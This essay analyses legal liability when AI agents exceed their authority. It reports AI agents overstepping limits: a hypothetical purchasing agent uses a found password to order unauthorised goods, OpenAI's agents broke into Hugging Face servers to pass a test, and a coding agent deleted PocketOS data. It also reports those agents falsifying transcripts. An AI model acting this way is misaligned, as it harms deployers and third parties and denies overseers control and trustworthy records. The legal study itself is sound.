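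Treating an AI system as a tool rather than an agent is harder on the deployer in contract but can help it in tort. In contract, the tool view leaves no separate agent who could exceed its authority, so the bracket order is the furniture maker's own message. In tort, vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else, and a tool can't commit one, so the victim has to show that the deployer itself was careless.

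Gabison and Xian describe two ways to hold a deployer liable, both borrowed from the law on employers. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor it properly. They expect closer supervision of an agent that orders the materials for a new public library than of one that books a holiday. Both claims require the deployer to have been at fault. Courts or legislatures would have to extend the law to make deployers liable for AI agents exactly as they are for employees.

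California has taken a smaller step. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The victim must still prove the rest of the claim.

A company that runs software can be a legal agent, even though the software itself cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which screens candidates for employers, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. If a developer runs the purchasing agent as a service and a court applies the same reasoning, the furniture maker might be able to recover from the developer. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for instance by building software that reliably discloses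 to outsiders whom it represents and what it may do. They would rather not apply that law to AI agents directly.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

American legislators adopted the tool view for contracts long before language models. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

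Another section attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which under the official commentary includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The furniture maker therefore can't escape the bracket order just because no human saw it. It could argue that the drafters had a more limited kind of machine in mind, since the commentary, as DeMott describes it, refers to a machine that acts within the limits of its programming. It is unclear what those limits are for an agent that finds a password and decides to use it.

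The Act's special rule on errors is little help to the furniture maker. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct it. A company whose own program makes the mistake must rely on ordinary contract law. American courts sometimes cancel a deal because one side made a mistake, typically when the other side had reason to know of it or when enforcing the deal would be unconscionable.

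The UN Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), adopted a more specific text in 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure for attribution, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The official guide lists factors that can help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It also states the general principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

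Article 8 is an optional exception. The other party may not rely on an action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The guide applies the article to programming errors and third-party interference, so it could cover an order caused by prompt injection.

The furniture maker would have an arguable case on the first condition, because it had told the agent to buy nothing and had given it an account that could not place orders. But by 2026 a careful business might expect an agent to use a password it finds. The second condition depends on what the supplier saw. If the supplier regularly received orders of this size from the director's account, it could rely on this one. If it had received a request that afternoon for a quote of up to $5,000, it should have phoned to check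 an order for ten times as much. Article 8 gives outsiders a reason to query strange orders without making them investigate normal ones. That seems sensible, and it leaves the deployer with the loss in the typical case.

Businesses can also settle the matter in advance, since both articles apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for that purpose. The Model Law leaves open how to decide what a company "knew" when only its software was involved. Singapore's courts faced that problem in *Quoine*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trading programs.

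The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

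Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal in *Moffatt*, which people often cite as proof that companies answer for their AI, based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not agency law. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. The chatbot was also answering customers' questions, as the airline had intended. The decision is good authority against the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity, but it helps the bracket supplier less, especially if the furniture maker had been careful.

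### What the deployer can control

The main objection to charging deployers is that they can't inspect or retrain the model. Gabison and Xian point out that users may struggle to judge whether an agent has a dangerous defect and may be unable to fix one they find. A small furniture maker can interview a purchasing assistant, call a former employer and watch the new hire for a few weeks. It can vet an AI agent in similar ways, but a good record may mean little after the developer updates the model. If liability should fall on whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply, the developer is sometimes the better choice.

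Supporters of deployer liability reply that the deployer controls other things that matter just as much. It picks the task, issues the credentials, sets the spending cap and decides which actions need a person's approval. In the bracket case, the easiest precaution was to move a password out of a shared folder, and only the furniture maker could have done that, because the developer did not know the folder existed. The law has also never made an employer's liability depend on understanding how an employee thinks. The London bus company could not have changed its driver's character, but it chose him, paid him and sent him out to compete for passengers.

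This reply is convincing when the loss came through access that the deployer granted or left unsecured. It is weaker if the furniture maker had kept the password in a secure vault and the agent broke in. The only further precaution the furniture maker could have taken was not to use the agent, so the case for charging it has to rest on fairness. The furniture maker chose to use the agent and stood to gain from it, and the supplier did neither.

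The reply is weaker still for consumers. Yeh could choose what to ask his assistant, but he probably had little say over when it stopped to ask for approval. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz think whether an agent can bind a consumer will depend partly on the disclosures and confirmation steps built into its workflow, and the developer of a ready-made assistant mostly decides those.

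## Who paid when trading programs ran out of control

Trading offers a more direct comparison to AI agents than the cases about bus drivers and auditors, which apply only by analogy. For decades, firms have let software buy and sell for them, and some of that software has made deals nobody at the firm wanted. The programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, but their deals raised the bracket supplier's question of whether the deal stands.

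### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, unintentionally flooded the market with orders. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight's router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop if switched on.

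In July 2012 Knight added new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. After about 45 minutes, Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Knight first put its loss on these positions at $440 million, while the SEC put it at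 more than $460 million.

Knight bore that loss itself and survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days. No manager had approved the trades, yet most of them stood. The traders on the other side had accepted valid orders from a large broker, and many would have resold the shares or made other trades relying on the deal before learning that something was wrong.

### When an exchange cancels a trade

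American exchanges cancel some trades as "clearly erroneous", mainly based on how far the price was from a reference price. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the price just before the crash. They chose that threshold afterwards, and traders who lost money on trades within it bore the loss themselves.

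The SEC then approved thresholds for cancelling trades that traders could know in advance. For an event affecting 20 or more stocks, the threshold was a 30% price move. Only six of the stocks that Knight's router traded had moved that far, so the exchanges cancelled trades in those six. Knight asked the SEC to let it undo more of its trades, and the SEC refused.

Cancelling a trade moves the loss to somebody else. Suppose a runaway program pushes a stock from $10 to $14. A trader sells the program 1,000 shares at $14 and buys 1,000 at $12 to deliver, expecting to make $2,000. The exchange then cancels the sale at $14, which is 40% above the starting price, but not the purchase at $12. When the stock falls back to $10, the trader, who did nothing wrong, has lost $2,000, and the firm with the faulty program has avoided a $4,000 loss.

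The best argument for a high threshold for cancelling trades is that a trader who sells at a wildly abnormal price has some reason to suspect an error and can wait before relying on the deal, while one who sells at 5% above the usual price does not. Markets would work badly if every trade with such a small price difference could be cancelled an hour later.

### The Market Access Rule

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges under the Market Access Rule. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under that rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

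The rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, makes brokers responsible for checking orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's system must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer's trading program has its own limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

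Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray positions, but nothing stopped the router from sending new orders after the account passed it. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff didn't usually read those messages, and nobody acted on them.

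Software-enforced limits are particularly useful when the trader is an AI model. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) cites research by Carlin and colleagues in which leading language models recommended stocks. The researchers told the models to keep beta, a measure of how strongly an investment moves with the market, between 0.9 and 1.1, and the models broke that limit. A check outside the model could have rejected their selections, whatever the reason for them, but it would catch only what somebody had thought to measure. A $100,000 cap on the furniture maker's orders would have let the $50,000 bracket order through.

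Knight's case also shows the risk of relying on liability alone to encourage containment. The firm stood to lose every dollar its router wasted, yet it had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the new code. The SEC thought such a procedure could have prevented the incident. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not broadly review the others.

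The rule does little for outsiders who have already lost money. The SEC found that the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Someone who bought one of those stocks from another seller that morning may have overpaid because of Knight. The $12 million penalty did not compensate these buyers, and few of them could have worked out how much they had lost.

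### What the programmer knew

Knight's trades stood under rules the market had set beforehand. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with an exchange whose rules had no usable provision for cancelling absurd trades.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also supplied most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that posted those offers. Over the next six days the exchange ran out of orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The shortage distorted the exchange's calculations of whether two customers could repay ether they had borrowed from Quoine, so its software automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

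That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether into its program so that it could keep running without market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine said in a risk statement elsewhere on its website that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that this statement was not part of the contract. The Court of Appeal agreed that Quoine had no contractual right to cancel.

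Quoine's other main defence was that the contracts rested on a mistake. In Singapore a court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knew. A court may also do so if the other side merely ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But two programs had made these deals without anyone on either side knowing, so it was unclear whose knowledge counted.

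Four of the five judges asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or ought to have known when he wrote the program that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything that he, or anyone running the program, learned before the trades. Boonen had already cut the fallback price from 50 bitcoin to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he chose it mainly to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but what he realized that morning did not matter because the contracts already existed.

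The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Anyone told of a sale at 250 times the market rate would suspect a computer failure, as Boonen did at once. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He also relied on B2C2's failure to show that it would suffer by giving the bitcoin back, but accepted that a court could refuse to undo the trades if B2C2 had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

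The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through software without reserving a right to review the terms, and that a court should not give them one afterwards. This argument is strong when both parties are professionals, who can agree on a cancellation rule in advance. It is harsher on the two customers, because Quoine's software made the purchases for them. Mance noted in passing that there was at least a question whether Quoine had apparent authority to sell bitcoin that one of the customers did not own.

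The majority's test fits AI agents poorly. It relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. When a program is deterministic, the programmer's intentions are a reasonable guide to why it acted as it did. But the engineers who trained a language model have probably never heard of the furniture maker, and the manager who typed the agent's instructions could not predict how it would carry them out.

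Suppose the furniture maker's agent mistakenly offers $2,500 for each $10 bracket, and the supplier's own AI sales agent accepts at 2 a.m. Nobody at the supplier planned to exploit such an error or knew about this one, so under the majority's test the contract would probably stand. It might stand even if the sales agent wrote in its reasoning that the price must be a typing error. If a human clerk had written the same note, the furniture maker would have a good defence. The test would therefore give companies a reason to let software accept orders overnight and to keep staff from reading its logs until morning.

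A later court could avoid this result. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) interprets his decision as leaving room for a different outcome when a system acts independently of its programmers. IMDA's group, which met in Singapore six years after the appeal, suggested that responsibility for unforeseeable acts might depend partly on how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, which is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's.

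Mance's test is easy to apply to the $2,500 bracket because it does not require anyone to have known about the mistake at the time. It would probably not help the furniture maker with the original order, because the price was ordinary.

Legal rules that depend on what somebody believed can also leave the owner of an automated system unprotected. According to *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, by the law firm Dechert, Denmark's tax authority lost a £1.4 billion fraud claim in England because the court ruled that the authority's automated system had not been misled into paying refunds. Dechert thinks such claims can still succeed if the system's design proves that the system relied on the false statement. That is likely to be harder to prove for a language model than for a program that reads a particular box on a form.

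### Recovering the loss from someone else

After a firm pays for a trading loss, it may try to recover the money from whoever caused it. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up positions of about €50 billion, far beyond his limits, and hidden them with fictitious trades and forged emails. The bank honoured the trades, closed the positions and lost €4.9 billion.

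A French court convicted Kerviel, and the Paris appeal court ordered him to repay all of it. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but set aside the damages. Éric Dezeuze's *Faute contre fraude* (2016), a note by a French lawyer, explains that the court abandoned a rule that had barred criminal courts from reducing compensation for victims of deliberate property crimes, even when the victims' own fault had contributed to the loss. In September 2016 the appeal court in Versailles reduced the damages to €1 million. It found that Kerviel's managers had missed repeated warnings, and that the bank's poor security and supervision had made the fraud possible and delayed its discovery.

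Kerviel's share was about 0.02% of the loss, which seems very low for someone who forged emails to hide his trades. Societe Generale called the award "realistic" given his capacity to pay. Dezeuze instead attributes it to the bank's faults, and Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank* quotes the finding that the bank "had a major and decisive role". Both his finances and the bank's faults may have influenced the court, so the figure is a poor guide to how a judge would divide a loss between two solvent companies. The principle that a victim's own faults can reduce its damages is more useful. If the furniture maker sued the developer of its purchasing agent, the developer would point to the password in the shared folder and ask for a similar reduction.

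*Tyndaris v VWM* is closer to that dispute, because an outside supplier ran the AI system for a client. According to Simmons & Simmons, Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed in 2017 to manage an account for VWM using trading signals from an AI system called K1. VWM, the investment company of the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan, wanted trading without human intervention. VWM lost about $22 million in under three months, including about $20 million on 14 February 2018, and demanded that Tyndaris stop. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

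Much of the argument was about the *stop-loss*, the point at which a fund automatically sells to prevent further losses. The fund sold on 14 February, and the market recovered within hours. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that Li said he was told K1 would set the stop-loss itself each day. Raffaele Costa, who ran Tyndaris, denied this and said he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, said it was not designed to set stop-losses at all. If Costa and Mattes were right, a person may have made the decision that cost VWM most of its money.

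The trial was due in mid-2020. There appears to be no published judgment on liability, and the parties probably settled. The case therefore sets no precedent on AI, but the pleadings suggest how a client is likely to sue its supplier. VWM relied on what Tyndaris had said about the system and how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested it, so it did not need to prove that K1 had departed from its instructions.

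Regulators have recovered money for clients on similar grounds. Investment Executive reports that an investment firm paid $170 million in the United States to settle allegations that it moved its best traders to an internal fund and replaced them with an underperforming algorithm without properly telling outside investors. The firm did not admit the allegations, which concerned disclosure rather than a program that broke its limits.

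### How trading differs from other work

Knight and Société Générale paid their counterparties for trades they never wanted. Those cases support making a deployer honour its agent's deals, at least when the price looks normal. The *Quoine* case supports this less directly, because B2C2 won even though its program produced the absurd price. Quoine, whose own systems had failed, was held liable for cancelling the trades.

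Everyone in these markets had agreed to a set of rules before trading. Hugging Face had not agreed to any rules covering a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, and the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had no agreement with the developer of the coding agent PocketOS used. An exchange also records who traded and when, and the market price is a good estimate of what a mistaken trade should have cost. Custom steel brackets have no market price, and the supplier can't quickly resell them.

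Brokers must also hold capital in reserve, and a clearing house normally stands between the two sides of a share trade and pays if one of them fails. Even so, Knight nearly collapsed. By contrast, a furniture maker can run a purchasing agent with almost no money in the bank.

Most of the victims in these cases were other traders, who could have protected themselves with limits or cancellation clauses. People who got a bad price because of Knight's orders had no contract with Knight to sue on. Knight ran its own router and made the changes that broke it, so nobody had to decide whether the software's user or a separate developer should bear the loss.

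## The case for charging the developer: defective products and strict liability

Unlike Knight Capital, which ran its own router, the furniture maker rents its purchasing agent from a developer. The developer decided how to train the agent, which tools to give it and when it should stop and ask. People who want developers to pay argue that these decisions do more to prevent unauthorized acts than anything a customer does afterwards.

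When an agent meets an obstacle, its training largely determines whether it tends to stop, ask for help or look for a way around. The furniture maker can tell the agent to buy nothing, but it can't make the agent less inclined to try a password it finds. The developer can retrain the agent, or add a check outside the model that holds every order until a person approves it. Either change protects every customer. Otherwise, each customer has to discover the weakness alone, many of them by losing money.

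The developer is also likely to spot the problem first. A customer might see one strange order in a year, while the developer has its own test results and complaints from all its customers. It can spread the cost among those customers, too. If an agent's unauthorized orders cost $2 million a year and 10,000 firms use it, adding $200 to each annual subscription would cover the losses. A small supplier would find a single $50,000 loss much harder to absorb.

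The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, makes a similar argument for a model state law. It adds that developers routinely use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is more skeptical and compares supporters of AI liability to an earlier generation of well-meaning tort reformers, but it also questions whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risk.

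In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that strict liability should fall on the party better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. If the director's password was in a shared folder, that party is probably the furniture maker. If the agent broke into a secure vault to get the password, the developer is the better choice. The case for charging the deployer was also weakest in that situation.

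### The White House, Congress and Gabriel Weil

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

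Existing law often doesn't make creators liable, which weakens this position. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes or on how careful a developer has to be. American product liability is also mostly state law. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, Weil (2025) objected in *The Case for AI Liability* that it could remove emerging forms of accountability without replacing them. A moratorium broad enough to cover state liability rules would block many of the lawsuits Bessent is counting on.

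Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help Hugging Face more than PocketOS, because PocketOS had chosen to use the agent that deleted its data. The draft could still change a good deal.

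Some of the support comes from outside Trahan's party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley calling agents "a product" whose makers should be responsible for serious harm. At the same hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. However, the bill Hawley has since put forward with Senator Chris Murphy would require some fault for liability.

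Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed the most detailed argument for strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Anyone who blasts rock near a house pays for the damage even if they were careful, because the law treats blasting as *abnormally dangerous*, meaning it is uncommon and creates large risks despite precautions. Weil thinks the development of frontier AI models belongs in the same category.

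Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits some agents better than others. Courts have mostly applied it to physical harm, so it could plausibly cover a model that shuts down a hospital. It is harder to apply to an agent that buys too many brackets, which is neither uncommon nor physically dangerous. A court might treat training a frontier model as the relevant activity, since few companies do it, but it would still have to explain why the financial loss from a mistaken order should be treated like the physical harm from an explosion.

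Weil also has a proposal for harms too large for any company to pay for. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes it as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". The main tool is *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets neglects containment. Each year this creates a 1 in 100 chance of a break-in that costs $1 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is

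$$0.01 \times \$1\text{ million} + 0.0001 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$10.01\text{ million a year.}$$

With ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay only about $110,000 a year, because the disaster would bankrupt it after the first $1 billion. To close the gap, a court would have to add about $990 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller break-in occurred.

This would give a developer reason to take incidents like the Hugging Face breach seriously even when the victim can prove only a small loss. But the award in the example is 990 times the harm, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The award also depends on the estimated chance of 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows how to measure that chance. If it were really 1 in 1,000,000, the right addition would be about $9.9 million.

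### When a missing approval step is a defect

Until a law like the CLAIM Act passes, an American victim who wants the developer to pay without having to prove carelessness will usually argue that the agent was a defective product. The agent that placed the bracket order worked as built, so the complaint would be about its design. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

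The obvious alternative for the purchasing agent is an approval step before any order. A court would compare the cost of that step with the losses it prevents. Suppose the developer's 10,000 customers each place 200 orders a year, and approving an order takes a minute of work, worth 50 cents. Approval then costs $1 million a year. If one order in 50,000 is unauthorized and each unauthorized order loses $50,000, the yearly loss is $2 million. An approval step that catches three-quarters of them prevents $1.5 million in losses, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out looks unreasonable.

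The result depends on whether people read what they approve. If they click through most requests and catch only 40% of the bad orders, the approval step saves $800,000 and the developer wins. The supplier's lawyer could propose requiring approval only for orders above $5,000. If one order in twenty is that large, the cost falls to $50,000 a year, and people who see fewer requests may read them more carefully. To catch the order in this case, the check would also have had to recognize that it was placed with somebody else's login.

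A claimant can show that such designs are practical by pointing to products that already have them. Yao notes that Anthropic's Claude Code may require approval before it edits files or runs commands, and that OpenAI's Codex has similar controls. These controls mainly guard against technical risks, though, and Yao wants similar checks before an agent makes a large financial commitment or publishes claims about someone.

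Another obstacle is that software may not count as a product. The 1998 restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), describes the results for software as inconsistent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide, a federal court let a product liability claim proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction should help people who sue over an agent, since they usually object to something it did.

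The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a provision that would let a court infer a defect from the incident itself, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes alone did not produce this one. This would help a victim who has no access to the developer's code or test results. According to the National Law Review, deployers could be liable under the bill for misuse or unauthorized modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent.

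Strict liability for a defective design is less strict than its name suggests. If the developer had already adopted every reasonable safeguard and the agent placed the order anyway, the claim would probably fail because the claimant could not point to a better design. The CLAIM Act differs most from existing law in these cases.

The bracket supplier has a more serious problem, because product liability generally covers only injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. Even if the supplier proved that the agent needed an approval step, it could not recover the price of the contract, which is pure economic loss. PocketOS could argue that its deleted data was property, although that is unsettled. Since most agents handle money and information, a law that makes developers strictly liable would need to be clear about whether it covers financial loss.

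### Yao's test for the agent's log

Most proposals for charging the developer treat all of an agent's mistakes alike. Yao's *Acting with AI*, the paper that recounts the Davos sponsorship, instead divides interactions between people and AI systems into pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift. It further divides joint planning by whether the person or the AI system sets the plan.

| Type of interaction | Yao's example | Closest existing law | Who is likely to pay |
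|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step | Ordinary product liability | The developer, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: the agent pursues a person's goal | The Davos sponsorship | Rules on independent contractors | The developer, tool provider or deployer, if safeguards were missing |
| Joint planning: a person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers who filed court cases invented by ChatGPT | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, unless the product hid its uncertainty |
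| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot that begins encouraging self-harm unprompted | Frolic, then strict product liability | The developer |

To decide which type applies, a court would use the agent's log, the timestamped record of its instructions, messages and tool calls, to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared functions and permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk action, such as one that was irreversible or legally significant, without asking for confirmation?

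The answer to the question about the chain usually determines the category. An agent that uses a forbidden means to reach its user's goal is still engaged in joint planning, but it has drifted if it substitutes a goal of its own. If the purchasing agent signed the bracket order to hold a good price, that would be joint planning, and the log would connect the order to the furniture maker's need for brackets. If it signed to increase its count of completed purchases, it drifted. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were looking for clues about how to pass their assigned test, so even that attack may count as joint planning.

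Yao puts the Davos deal in joint planning too, because Sebastian Heyneman asked for a speaking slot or meetings and the agent chose the sponsorship as the way to get them. Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor to produce a result and leaves the methods to the contractor. That person is generally not liable if the contractor's methods are wrongful. Heyneman's request should therefore not count as authorization for a five-figure payment, and the developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable if the agent could agree to one without a spending cap or confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments.

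That result seems fair, but the contractor rule doesn't quite produce it, because the rule concerns torts and the sponsorship was a promise to pay. A contractor with actual or apparent authority can still bind the client to a contract, so the organizers' claim would depend on the rules of authority. The contractor rule could also protect careless deployers, since a deployer that gives a vague instruction and stops watching has less control over the agent's methods. Yao's exception for people who knowingly grant broad powers would apply to some of these deployers, but probably not to those who never thought about how much power they were granting.

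The treatment of drift has a larger gap. When an employee goes on a frolic, the employer's liability ends and the victim can sue the employee, but the law does not transfer the claim to the college that trained the employee. Calling an agent's behavior a frolic can therefore release the user but can't make the developer liable. Yao relies on product law to hold the developer liable, arguing that the design was defective because the agent could abandon the shared plan without a mandatory check against the user's goals.

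The victim must then prove the usual elements of a product claim. Any agent can probably depart from a plan sometimes, so a court would want to know what check was missing and whether it would have worked. If the claim fails because the loss was purely financial, the victim may recover nothing, since the frolic rule has already released the user. The rule would protect victims better if the user stayed liable until someone established a claim against the developer.

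It is also doubtful that frolic applies to software. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) quotes DeMott's recent description of agentic AI as a tool of its developer and user, "not the common law agent of either". One response is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have acted wrongfully. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that this comparison will become strained as agents do things no human can, such as delegating tasks to copies of themselves.

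The four questions are useful even without the frolic rule, because answering them shows what went wrong and which safeguard might have stopped it. But the answers depend on a trustworthy log, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Yao would require tamper-evident records and let courts draw conclusions against whichever developer or deployer controlled the logging and failed to keep such records. This rule is sensible because the easiest defence would otherwise be to record nothing.

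### The EU Product Liability Directive

Whether software is a product is disputed in the United States, but the European Union has settled the question by statute. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a law from 1985, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer and can't exclude its liability through a contract with the injured person.

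Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm, so a developer has a weak defense if it argues that it did not expect what its agent did.

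The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose it, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

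The developer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from an update under its control. In most countries, it can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue if the defect is an agent's general tendency to exceed its limits, because developers have tested for this tendency and written about it.

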